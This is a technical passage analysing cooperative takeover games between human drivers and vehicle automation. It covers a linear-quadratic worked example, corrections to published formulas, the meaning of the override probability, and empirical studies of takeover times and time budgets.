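The override limits how much two independent players can lose by failing to coordinate. Both players staying idle stops being an equilibrium once D exceeds h/p, because the human then gains by acting alone. At one step, the most the pair can lose by staying idle instead of handing off is therefore h/p − (h + a). With h = 0.35 and a = 0.2 again, this limit is 0.325 in a car where p is 0.4 and 2.95 in one where p is 0.1. A joint planner would never use the override in either car, so it would find the two equally good and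 might conclude that there was no point in improving the override. In the other direction, where the automation has no override, the possible loss has no limit.

The game identifies when a driver and an automation with the same goal could still fail to reach the best outcome, and how large the loss could be. This is a better reason to use the game than its readable thresholds or its extension to players with different information. Neither *Flip Co-op* nor *Flip-Team* uses it this way, because both go straight to a single recommended pair. The same one-player comparisons also apply to players with different costs, who may have no single best pair.

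Multiple equilibria also complicate the backward calculation. Boutilier points out that a situation is hard to value when agents may fail to coordinate, because its value depends on what they will do when they get there. Suppose the car will reach the situation with D = 0.6 and p = 0.4 at the next step if the automation is still driving. The cost from that point is 0.05 lower if the driver and the automation complete the handoff than if both stay idle. One step earlier, the gap might then be 0.52 if they expect to coordinate later and 0.57 if they do not. The boundary for a handoff is 0.55, so they should leave the automation on for now if they expect to coordinate later, and otherwise hand over at once.

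## A worked example with linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The cost gap D, which has so far been given, in practice comes from the backward calculation. That calculation needs a cost-to-go for every possible vehicle state, and there are infinitely many states because a car's distance from the lane centre varies continuously. A designer could store one cost for each point on a grid, but each extra variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 values each for offset, angle and speed, the grid has a million points.

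Banik and Hovakimyan avoid the grid by requiring that the vehicle's next state be a linear function of its current state and the steering input, that each party steer in proportion to the error, and that every cost be quadratic. *Flip Co-op* and *Flip-Team* illustrate the method with the same example, which has a single state variable x. The papers give x no physical meaning, but it is easiest to picture as the car's distance from the lane centre.

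### Why one coefficient per driver is enough

Once the steering laws are fixed, each step multiplies x by 0.91 when the human steers and by 0.94 when the automation does. After ten steps, a one-metre error therefore shrinks to 39 centimetres under human steering and to 54 centimetres under automated steering.

The human steers better than the automation but has a higher running cost, 1.2x² per step in state H compared with 1.0x² in state A. The takeover costs are 0.35x² for the human and 0.2x² for the automation, so in this section h and a stand for the coefficients 0.35 and 0.2.

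Suppose the cost-to-go at the next step is some number P times the square of the error at that step. If the human drives, the error will be 0.91x, and the cost is P × (0.91x)², or 0.8281P × x². Every entry in the two cost tables of the previous section is likewise a number times x². Since x² is never negative, the entry with the smallest number has the lowest cost for every x. Adding the running cost gives another number times x². The terminal cost also has this form, so the argument repeats back to the first step, and the computer has to store only two numbers per step, PH for state H and PA for state A.

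The best action is independent of x only if takeover costs grow with x², which is a strange assumption about a driver. It makes the cost of a takeover zero at the centre of the lane and quadruples it whenever the error doubles, although putting down a book takes the same effort wherever the car is in the lane. With a fixed takeover cost of 0.55, a gap of 0.59x² would justify a takeover at x = 1 but not at x = 0.5, so the best action would depend on x again.

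### The two recursions

Let P′H and P′A be the coefficients at the next step. The cost-to-go is 0.8281P′H × x² if the human drives next and 0.8836P′A × x² if the automation does. Removing the pairs that never have the lowest cost leaves two candidates in state H and three in state A.

PH = 1.2 + the smaller of

- 0.8281P′H (both idle)
- 0.8836P′A + 0.55 (handoff)

PA = 1.0 + the smallest of

- 0.8836P′A (both idle)
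- p × 0.8281P′H + (1 − p) × 0.8836P′A + 0.35 (override)
- 0.8281P′H + 0.55 (handoff)

The cost gap D is (0.8836P′A − 0.8281P′H) × x².

The signs here come from the cost tables because Corollary 1 of *Flip Co-op* has them wrong for state A. It reverses the cost difference, subtracting the automation's cost from the human's, but keeps the same positive thresholds. As printed, it leaves the automation in control only if the human's cost would exceed the automation's by more than h/p. A takeover would then occur even between two equally good drivers, adding a takeover cost with no benefit. The override formula also multiplies the human's coefficient by 0.91 × 0.94 instead of 0.91 × 0.91. The paper's general theorem has the signs right, so these appear to be substitution errors, and *Flip-Team* corrects both.

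### Counting back from the end

The papers plot PH and PA but do not list the terminal coefficients for this example. Banik and Hovakimyan say that the costs stay the same over time, which suggests coefficients of 1.2 and 1.0. The numbers below are recalculated from those values, assuming that the driver and the automation choose the lowest-cost pair of actions at every step.

| Steps remaining | PH | PA | D at the preceding decision, for x = 1 |
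|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 1.000 | −0.110 |
| 1 | 2.194 | 1.884 | −0.152 |
| 4 | 4.262 | 3.964 | −0.027 |
| 5 | 4.730 | 4.502 | 0.062 |
| 7 | 5.437 | 5.399 | 0.268 |
| 8 | 5.702 | 5.770 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 6.104 | 6.389 | 0.590 |

Near the end of the trip, the automation has the lower total cost because its running cost is lower and too few steps remain for the human's better steering to make up the difference. Eight or more steps from the end, the human has the lower total cost. If the human drove the whole way, each step would add 0.8281 times the cost of the step before, and the total over a very long trip would approach 1.2 / (1 − 0.8281) = 6.98. If the automation drove the whole way, the total would approach 1.0 / (1 − 0.8836) = 8.59.

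The gap D turns positive before PH and PA cross. With five steps remaining, the automation still has the lower coefficient, but D is already 0.062 because it also reflects that the human would leave the car closer to the centre. Neither a positive gap nor the crossing justifies a takeover by itself.

### The handoff with ten steps to come

At p = 0.4, control should pass from the automation to the human when D reaches h + a = 0.55. With nine steps still to come after the current one, D is 0.485, which is too small. With ten still to come it is 0.590, and for x = 1 the three candidates are:

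| Pair of actions | Coefficient PA |
|---|---|
| Both idle | 1.0 + 0.8836 × 6.389 = 6.645 |
| Override | 6.645 − 0.4 × 0.590 + 0.35 = 6.759 |
| Handoff | 6.645 − 0.590 + 0.55 = 6.605 |

Handing off lowers the total cost by 0.04, or 0.6%. This is the first optimal handoff in the backward calculation, so it is the last one in the trip. After any later handoff, the human would not have enough time to offset the 0.55.

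From this point backward, PA is always PH + 0.35, because a handoff adds 0.55 but the automation's running cost for that one step is 0.2 lower than the human's. The gap then stays between 0.656 and 0.697, so a handoff remains the best choice at every earlier step. If the automation is driving at the start of a long trip, the pair should hand control to the human at once, which lowers the long-run coefficient from 8.59 to 7.33.

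Control never passes the other way, from the driver to the automation. That would require D to fall to −0.55, but its lowest value is about −0.152, at the second-to-last decision. Automated driving would have a lower cost over the last few steps, but the difference is much smaller than the cost of the handoff.

Applied literally, the faulty rule printed in *Flip-Team*, with its threshold of 0.875, gives a different plan. Working backward from the final step, the calculation reaches its first handoff only when thirteen steps remain. Among the earlier steps, the rule calls for a handoff at only one in three. Each handoff lowers PA, which brings the gap at the preceding decision back below 0.875, and the calculation must go back through two steps without a handoff before the gap is large enough again.

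### How this compares with the published figures

*Flip Co-op* uses a horizon of 30 steps and *Flip-Team* uses 40. Some of their results agree with the recalculation. Banik and Hovakimyan report that, at p = 0.4, the two coefficients cross, with the automation's higher at the start and lower towards the end, as in the table above. In *Flip-Team* (2026), an override is the best action in 32 of the 40 steps at p = 0.9, compared with 31 in the recalculation.

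The recalculation does not reproduce the policies that both papers describe at lower values of p. At p = 0.4, both papers describe control passing from the human to the automation, which happens early in the horizon in *Flip-Team*. The recalculation has no such handoff at any step. At p = 0.55, *Flip Co-op* describes control returning to the automation near the end, and both papers describe behaviour that jumps back and forth. But the coefficients and policies should be identical at p = 0.4 and p = 0.55, because p appears in the recursions only in the override entry, which is never the smallest at either value.

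A different terminal cost could explain a handoff to the automation at the end. If the human's terminal coefficient were above about 1.73 and the automation's stayed at 1.0, control should switch to the automation at the last step. A different terminal cost could hardly explain an early handoff, because with 30 steps remaining the terminal coefficients carry less than 3% of their weight. The faulty thresholds don't fully explain the results either, since they make the policy alternate at p = 0.4 but, under the same assumptions, not at p = 0.55. The published parameters and formulas are not enough to find the cause.

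### More than one state variable

With two state variables, such as the offset and angle in the lane-keeping example, the cost-to-go of a fixed plan is still quadratic, but it has terms for the offset squared, the angle squared and their product. Engineers write it as xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. We can no longer compare two actions by comparing two numbers, because one action's cost-to-go can be lower for some combinations of offset and angle and higher for others.

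The lane-keeping model in *Flip-Team* shows this at its last step, if the terminal costs again equal the running costs. The terminal cost is 1.5 × offset² + 1.0 × angle² for the human and 1.0 × offset² + 0.8 × angle² for the automation. The handoff cost is 0.6 × offset² + 0.45 × angle². Suppose the human is driving and the car is half a metre left of centre. The costs below leave out the running cost of the current step, which is the same for both choices.

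| Where the car is pointing | Both idle | Handoff to the automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 radians further left | 0.496 | 0.482 |
| Straight ahead | 0.377 | 0.401 |
| 0.05 radians back towards the centre | 0.278 | 0.336 |

Steering changes the angle first and the offset one step later, so the car ends up at the same offset whoever drives. If it is drifting outward, it finishes 57.5 centimetres from the centre, and the human's higher cost for that offset outweighs the cost of a handoff. If it is heading back, it finishes at 42.5 centimetres, and a handoff would cost more than it saves. Doubling both the offset and the angle would quadruple every cost and leave the choice unchanged. The best action depends only on the direction of x, which is the signed ratio of angle to offset.

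Banik and Hovakimyan make conflicting claims about whether takeover strategies depend on the state. *Flip Co-op* calls its strategies for linear-quadratic problems "independent of state". *Flip-Team* lists switching thresholds independent of the continuous state among its contributions, but its lane-keeping example explains that an override may be optimal in some directions and not in others. The explanation in the example is correct, so the decision to take over can depend on the state. The amount of computation does not, because the recursion works with matrices and needs no grid.

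Earlier work on adversarial games had a similar limit. Banik and Bopardikar (2023), in *FlipDyn with Control*, solved the one-variable case exactly but offered only approximate policies and bounds for several variables. In their game the players randomize, and the resulting cost contains the product of the two takeover costs divided by the gap. This term has the form x² × x² / x² = x² with one variable, but it is generally not quadratic with several. Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan (2024), in *FlipDyn in Graphs*, which extends the takeover game to networks, kept to one variable to make the problem tractable. The cooperative games have no such ratio because nobody randomizes, but solving them still requires taking the minimum of several quadratics, which is generally not quadratic either.

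### How the exact answer grows

In the table above, the cost-to-go in state H is the lower of two quadratics. One step earlier, each of the pair's options leads to a cost that is a minimum of several quadratics, so there are more to compare. An override adds the most, because any plan that might be best after a success can be paired with any plan that might be best after a failure. With one quadratic for each driver at the end, there can be as many as 87 in state H and 1,223 in state A four steps earlier. Many of these would not be the lowest for any x, and a program could discard them.

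The same problem arises in systems without a human. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2025), in *An optimistic planning algorithm for switched discrete-time LQR*, study a controller that picks both a mode and a continuous input, such as a car's gear and throttle. For any fixed sequence of modes, the cost is a single quadratic, but approximating the best cost over all sequences takes a set of quadratics that grows exponentially. Their algorithm solves the problem only for the current state and extends the most promising sequence first, which usually lets it skip many of the others. A takeover system could plan in a similar way, but it would have to account for overrides that fail.

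With an infinite horizon, a finite list of quadratics may not give the exact optimal cost. Berger (2025), in *On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems*, constructs a two-variable system with two modes that shrink the state and rotate it by different angles. The best mode depends on the direction of x, and the optimal cost has kinks arbitrarily close to every point, so no finite set of smooth pieces can describe it. The example has no takeover costs or random overrides, and the takeover games have finite horizons, so a finite list is always enough for them. The example also does not rule out good approximations, since Berger cites an earlier result that the finite-horizon cost converges exponentially to the infinite-horizon cost.

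### Choosing one action for every state

*Flip-Team* keeps a single matrix per driver by making one choice for all x at each step of the backward calculation. In state H, it uses the idle matrix if staying idle is better for every x, and the handoff matrix otherwise. At the last lane-keeping step, staying idle is better for only some x, so the recursion assumes a handoff for every x. For the car that is already heading back to the centre, this gives a cost of 0.336, although the pair could have achieved 0.278 by staying idle.

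The resulting matrix gives the exact cost of a restricted policy in which the pair must take the same action wherever the car is. Since the pair could follow that policy, the optimal cost cannot be higher, so the recursion gives an upper bound on it. The lane-keeping results in *Flip-Team* depend on matrices of this kind.

During the drive, the policy in *Flip-Team* uses the car's actual offset and angle. If the software then compares all four entries and takes the smallest, the expected cost is at most the bound, because the restricted policy's action is among the options at every step. The theorem in Banik and Hovakimyan's drone paper selects the action by comparing matrices, without using the drone's current state, so it prescribes the same action whether the drone is falling towards its target altitude or climbing away from it.

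## What the override probability means and when it matters

In the one-variable example, raising p from 0.4 to 0.55 changed nothing, but at p = 0.9 an override was the best action at most steps. To estimate p for a real car, a designer must first know what to measure, and Banik and Hovakimyan define p differently in each of their three papers.

### Three meanings for one symbol

In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan call p the probability of the human's intent. They write that nobody can measure p directly and that it may vary with the vehicle state and over time. They also suggest that p reflects a mismatch between what the human and the automation want, and would be 1 if their goals matched perfectly.

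In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan define p as the chance that an override attempt succeeds once the human has decided to intervene. An attempt can fail because the interface is slow or because of how the car arbitrates between inputs. Their drone paper defines p as the human's propensity to intervene, which depends on trust, mental load and how critical the task is. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, an override "succeeds only with probability" p, as in *Flip-Team*.

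The propensity to intervene and the chance that an intervention succeeds are different quantities, as two hypothetical cars show. In the first, the driver tries to take over in only a fifth of the situations that call for it, but the car always yields, so the propensity is 0.2 and the chance of success is 1. In the second, the driver tries every time, but the car yields to only a fifth of the attempts, so the values are reversed. Both drivers end up with control in a fifth of these situations.

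In the transition rule, p is the chance that a human's attempt to take control succeeds. The rule applies p only when the human acts and the automation is idle, and a human who stays idle never gains control, whatever p is. The human's action already represents the decision to try, so p can only describe what happens next. Matching the two parties' goals would therefore not necessarily raise p to 1. They already share a single cost in the game where p is below 1, and agreeing on the goal would not speed up a slow interface.

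Other researchers separate willingness from ability. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, treats the intention to intervene and the ability to control the vehicle as separate components of readiness that develop at different rates. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, built a game in which a control system for renewable energy plants can ask an operator to install a processing node by hand. The operator's willingness falls with stress, their capability rises with training, and the chance that the node gets installed is the product of the two. An operator with a stress level of 4 out of 10 and a training level of 0.7 has a willingness of 0.6 and a capability of 0.7, so the chance is 0.42. In a takeover game, only capability would belong in p, because willingness is already part of the human's choice.

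Confusing the two meanings of p can change which action is best. The earlier costs of h = 0.35 and a = 0.2, with p = 0.4 and a cost gap D of 0.6, give an example. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the human incurs h on every attempt, and an override costs 0.11 more than idling, as in the earlier table. If p is the chance that the human makes an attempt, and every attempt succeeds, the human incurs h only 40% of the time. Relative to idling, the override then costs 0.4 × (0.35 − 0.6) = −0.10 and a handoff costs −0.05, so the override is the best of the three. Under this second reading, an override beats idling whenever D exceeds h, however small p is.

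The numerical examples nevertheless use values of p that seem to reflect the driver's attention. In the path-tracking example in *Flip Co-op*, p rises from 0.1 on a straight to 0.8 in a bend, then falls back to 0.1. This eightfold rise is hard to explain if p is the probability that the car yields, though a bend may well make a driver that much more likely to intervene.

### The critical value of p

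The earlier comparison of the four action pairs showed that an override is the best action only when D lies between h/p and a/(1 − p). Such a gap can exist only if

h/p ≤ a/(1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by p(1 − p) gives h(1 − p) ≤ ap, and moving the terms with p to one side gives h ≤ p(h + a). The critical value is therefore

p* = h/(h + a)

In the one-variable example, p* is 0.35/0.55 = 0.636, and in the drone example it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. When the two takeover costs are equal, p* is 0.5. A higher request cost lowers p*, because it gives the pair more reason to avoid a request.

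Even when p reaches p*, an override is worthwhile only if D also falls within the range. Banik and Hovakimyan tested this by varying p from 0.1 to 0.9 in the one-variable example. Overrides first appeared at about p = 0.68 (0.66 in the recalculation) and spread to 32 of the 40 steps at p = 0.9.

Overrides start only at some p above 0.636 because the range of D in which an override is best is very narrow at first. At p = 0.64 and x = 1, it runs from 0.547 to 0.556. As we work backward from the end of the trip, D jumps from 0.485 at one decision to 0.590 at the next, so it skips over the range and the best action changes directly from idling to a handoff. At p = 0.9 the range runs from 0.39 to 2, and D stays inside it at every earlier step.

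In this example, a more reliable override lowers the cost only slightly for a driver and automation that coordinate perfectly. Below p*, raising p does not change the lowest possible cost. On a long trip that starts under automation, raising p to 0.9 lowers the cost coefficient from 7.33 to 7.19, or about 2%, and a perfect override would lower it only to 7.13. The benefit can be larger when the driver and automation fail to coordinate, because a reliable override limits their losses, as shown earlier.

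With several state variables, the takeover costs are matrices and the critical value can depend on the direction of x. In the drone paper, Banik and Hovakimyan bound it using eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in certain special directions. If R is the matrix for the human's takeover cost and S is the one for the automation's, then for every x other than zero

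smallest eigenvalue of (R + S)⁻¹R ≤ p*(x) ≤ largest eigenvalue of (R + S)⁻¹R

An override is never the best action below the lower bound. Above the upper bound, it can be the best action in any direction if D is in the right range.

In the lane-keeping example the matrices have no cross terms, so the eigenvalues are h/(h + a) for each variable. Both equal the 2/3 found earlier. Banik and Hovakimyan set p to 0.6, which is lower, so an override is never the best action. If the automation's cost coefficient for the angle were 0.3 instead of 0.15, the ratio for the angle would fall to 0.5. An override could then be best for a car that is in the centre of the lane but not pointing straight ahead, though still not for a car that is off centre and pointing straight ahead.

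### What a takeover request is worth

If the human is going to act anyway, a request gains (1 − p)D and costs a, as shown earlier. With D = 0.6 and a = 0.2, the results are:

| p | Gain from the request | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | +0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

When the override probability p is 1, a request is never worth making, however dangerous the road ahead, because the human can take control without it. A request is also useless if the human is not going to act, because in the model it cannot change the human's decision within the same step. It only removes obstacles to an attempt the human has already decided to make.

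Real takeover requests mainly alert drivers that they need to try to take control. In the simulator experiment in *Highly automated driving*, drivers could regain control after the alert by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. If those inputs had also worked without an alert, p would have been 1 and the alert would have been a waste in the model. But a driver who was reading could easily have missed the obstacle without an alert.

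The case is even clearer for a sleeping driver, who cannot compare D with h before hearing the takeover request. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some drivers had permission to sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. The takeover request raised the backrest, displayed a message, sounded a tone and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds.

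*Under pressure*, a small simulator study, compared an explicit failure with a silent one in which the turn signals stopped working. Nine drivers resumed control after the explicit failure and six after the silent one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Significantly fewer drivers did return to their word-search puzzle after the explicit failure. This fits the idea that a visible warning redirects attention, though the failures also differed in kind, so the warning may not be the only cause.

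A small change would let the model account for what the driver knows. Suppose every attempt succeeds, and let n be the chance that the driver notices the need to act without a request and r the chance with one. Acting saves D − h, so the request is worth

(r − n)(D − h) − a

For a driver who is reading, n might be 0.1 and r might be 0.9. With D = 3 and the usual takeover costs, the request is worth 0.8 × 2.65 − 0.2 = 1.92, even though the override is perfect. The published game in effect sets both n and r to 1, which leaves only the cost of the request.

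Feng proposes a similar test for vehicles that talk with their drivers. A question is worthwhile only if its benefit to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. This makes the meaning of *a* more concrete, since a driver answering a question has less attention left for the road.

### Estimating p from behaviour

Banik and Hovakimyan propose two ways to estimate p. The first uses repeated runs of the same task. For each time step, the designer takes the runs in which the automation was driving and had made no request, and calculates the share in which the human chose to override. If there were 16 such runs at step 12 and the human chose to override in 4 of them, the estimate for that step is 4/16 = 0.25.

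The second method, exponential smoothing, updates the estimate during a single run:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the human overrides, otherwise 0)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the estimate changes. With λ = 0.9 and a starting estimate of 0.25, one override raises the estimate to 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325. Ten idle steps then lower it to 0.11. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, an attentive driver who sees no reason to intervene for one second looks almost the same as one who has stopped paying attention.

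Both methods estimate how often the human chooses to override, but the transition rule requires the probability that a chosen override succeeds. Suppose three of the four attempts at step 12 gave the human control. The right estimate is then 3/4 = 0.75, which is above the drone example's critical value of 0.6, but the published method gives 0.25, which is below it. The published method therefore implies that the pair should never rely on an override, when in fact it sometimes can.

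The published estimates also depend on the policy they are supposed to inform. In the model, a human who follows the best policy overrides exactly when D is in the right range. The estimate for a given step and vehicle state would therefore tend towards 1 or 0, however reliable the override was. If p were below p*, the human would never override alone, and the estimate would settle at 0 even if half of all attempts would have worked.

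Counting successes is the right approach, but attempts may be rare, and three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true probability from about 0.3 to 0.95. Road data may not help much either. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from cars with Level 2 systems, each centred on a moment when the system disengaged. Such a sample doesn't count attempts that left the system engaged, so every attempt in it appears to succeed.

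The underlying driving logs could be more useful. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver began to intervene before the system disengaged, so a car could record the attempt and the transfer of control as separate events. Someone would still have to decide which brief touches of the wheel or brake were failed attempts.

Even the propensity to intervene is hard to predict from moment to moment. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine-learning models could anticipate takeovers in everyday Level 2 driving. When they withheld the signals that directly showed the override and ended each recording before it began, every model scored close to the base rate. Video, vehicle motion and the other remaining signals revealed little about who was about to intervene. Richer measurements, such as eye tracking, might improve the predictions.

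Talking to the driver could provide more information, but Feng points out that this changes the behaviour being measured. A driver who looks up after a question may understand the road ahead or may just be complying.

### Using p to design the car

Banik and Hovakimyan advise designers to alert the human or reduce the takeover costs if p is below the lower bound on p*. If p is consistently above the upper bound, they say the human may be intervening too much, and the designer could try to build trust in the automation. Designers can also adjust the two takeover costs to move the critical value towards the level of engagement they want.

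The first suggestion, alerting the driver, works under either reading. An alert might make a reluctant driver more likely to intervene. It would not make an unreliable override more reliable, but when p is low the model already recommends sending a request with every transfer to the human. A designer who wants to make an override more likely to succeed should change the interface, for example by reducing the steering force it requires.

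The second suggestion is risky. Under the transition rule, a high p means only that the car yields when the driver acts, not that drivers intervene too often. Even if p measured how often drivers intervene, comparing it with p* could not show whether they do so too often, because p* does not depend on D. Drivers may override frequently because the automation is performing badly, in which case encouraging them to trust it would make matters worse. Overrides when D is below h/p would be a better sign of excessive intervention.

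The third suggestion assumes that the designer can freely choose the costs. A designer can justify a lower h by making it easier to resume driving, which reduces a real burden, but not by just changing a number in the software. With h at 0.35, raising a from 0.2 to 0.35 lowers p* from 0.636 to 0.5, so the software would start to rely on overrides that fail almost half the time, even though neither the driver nor the car had changed.

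## How drivers respond to takeover requests

Drivers usually need seconds to take over, but the takeover games allow only a tenth of a second. The measured time depends partly on when the researcher considers the takeover complete.

### What takeover time measures

Researchers measure a driver's response time from the takeover request, but they use different end points. Some use the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, timed how long participants took to press a red button on the steering wheel. In their review, Liang and colleagues use the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. They cite evidence that the time to a deliberate input varies greatly between situations,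 while the time drivers need to get into position varies little, perhaps because getting into position is largely a reflex.

The average of 2.72 seconds is based on 520 cases from studies whose means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the data from four manufacturers, the means range only from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this difference as a warning that simulator results may not carry over to real cars, although the drivers and situations also differed. Takeover times are skewed, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

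Liang and colleagues count 23 influences on takeover time. In one experiment they list, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level, and older drivers were no slower. In another experiment, where drivers were reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. Gomaa and colleagues describe a study in which drivers on curved roads responded more slowly to urgent alerts than to non-urgent ones.

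Drivers also take longer to respond when they have a larger time budget. Gold and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.10 seconds when drivers had five seconds to take over, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. A designer therefore cannot measure takeover time under one time budget and assume that it holds under another.

### A quick response can still be a poor one

The driver's first deliberate input only begins the recovery. Wang and Zhou's recordings from real roads show whether the danger ended when the driver took control. The cars carried openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that either drove the car or recorded data while the factory system drove. The drivers often stepped in without a request, so the recordings cannot be used to measure takeover times.

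In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The median time until the danger had passed was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

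A driver who brakes lightly has taken over, but the time to collision can keep falling. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has five seconds. If neither car changes speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the following car decelerates, relative to the car ahead, by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap. In this example the threshold is 36/30, or 1.2 metres per second squared, and braking more gently than that only slows the fall.

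Researchers do not agree on how to score a takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, from steering angle to heart rate. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. The running cost in the takeover games could reflect either view. But with a fixed steering law for the human, a takeover in these games yields its full benefit too early.

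### How long the time budget should be

Seven seconds is a common time budget in experiments. The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they define success differently. The mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds. Subtracting takeover times from the recommended budgets left an average of 6.00 seconds, which the reviewers call the takeover buffer. Most of the recommended budget therefore comes after the driver has responded, and the driver uses it to finish the manoeuvre.

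Real cars can give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles that left their lane when their automation reached its limits. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Almost no driver who waited for the alert could have responded in time.

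In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose a time budget that varies with the driver and the situation, set by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. To find the right buffer, they tested 57 people in a fixed-base simulator, in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Participants watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. The three versions of this task required them to remember its position zero, one or two moves back. The car always issued its takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash ahead, and the driver had to pass the crash on the left. Each person did this nine times, once for each combination of the three memory tasks and three traffic densities.

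No participants crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and shorter times to collision. Harder memory tasks shortened the time to collision and made drivers feel less safe, but had no significant effect on how sharply they braked or steered. After each takeover, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than seven seconds.

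From these answers, the researchers derived a simple rule. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds to it, and otherwise it adds 5.30. The resulting time budgets had a 13% smaller average error against the drivers' stated preferences than a fixed seven seconds. This is weak support for the rule, because the added times came from the same drivers' preferences. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the same preferences, 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, which avoids this problem.

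Every budget in the experiment was seven seconds, so the buffer was always seven seconds minus the takeover time. A driver with a five-second buffer had responded in two seconds. The finding that performance levels off at buffers of five to six seconds therefore comes from comparing fast responders with slow ones, and does not show what would happen if the car gave the same driver more time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no participant experienced an adaptive budget.

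Gomaa and colleagues varied the time budget, giving 37 simulator participants 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. They recommend longer budgets for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings. The automation must detect the problem early enough to provide either budget. At 100 km/h, a budget of 9.25 seconds requires it to recognize an obstacle 257 metres ahead.

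### Modelling the first seconds after a takeover

A driver who has just taken over may misjudge distances, overreact to whatever is closest, or act late. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built these limits into a simulated driver. Its estimates of the distance to other cars contain random errors, which grow with distance up to a maximum. It is averse to looming, so it incurs a penalty when an object ahead rapidly grows larger in its view. Its steering and pedal commands take effect after a delay of up to two seconds.

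The researchers trained the simulated driver by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The driver earned reward for making progress, staying near the lane centre and keeping to a target speed, and lost reward for crashing or leaving the road. It trained for 50 million steps without the human limits, then for another 50 million with them. In the second stage, the software changed the limits' values every half second so that one program learned to drive under many combinations.

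During a real takeover, the model estimates the driver's limits from what the driver does. It simulates the last half second under 20 combinations of limits and gives more weight to those that best reproduce the car's actual path. It then simulates the next three seconds to predict whether the car will collide with something. It repeats these steps as new data arrive, so the estimated limits can change while the driver recovers.

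Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a full-size car cockpit surrounded by a projected road. Roadworks blocked the left lane, and the driver had to merge to the right, into traffic moving at 80 km/h. The takeover request came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead of the roadworks, while the driver was watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. Each driver completed 32 takeovers. About 27% of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision, compared with none in the seven-second experiment, which also required a lane change.

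On a sample of 200 of these collisions, the model gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5%. A version without the human limits did so in 41.5%, and a calculation that assumed constant speed and direction did so in 22.0%. For at least two seconds' warning, the figures were 58.5%, 0% and 15.0%. Every case in the sample ended in a collision, so the test gives no false alarm rate, and a system that warned constantly would have scored 100%.

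Sun and colleagues also compared the inferred limits with eye-tracking data. On average, more than three-quarters of the periods in which the model inferred unusually poor distance perception overlapped with unusual eye movements, as did about two-thirds of those for looming aversion. But any overlap counted as a match, and about 35% of all moments counted as unusual under one criterion alone, so many matches would have occurred by chance. About half of the unusual eye-movement periods linked to poor perception had no match in the model's inferences.

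A takeover game could replace its fixed human steering law with a driver model like this, but it would lose some of its simplicity. With a constant delay, the equations would stay linear if the vehicle state also stored the steering commands that had not yet taken effect. A two-second delay with steps of a tenth of a second would require storing 20 commands. The looming penalty is not quadratic, so the method that needs only one matrix per driver would no longer apply.

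### Whether drivers weigh gains and losses

The games also assume that drivers compare expected costs and choose the lower one. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, tested something close to this by asking when people accept or reject an automated car's suggestions. First, 315 people rated the outcomes of three decisions on a scale from −10 to 10. In the riskiest, the car is at an intersection and suggests either avoiding a vehicle in the blind spot or carrying on because there is none. The participants assumed that the suggestion was correct and gave these average ratings:

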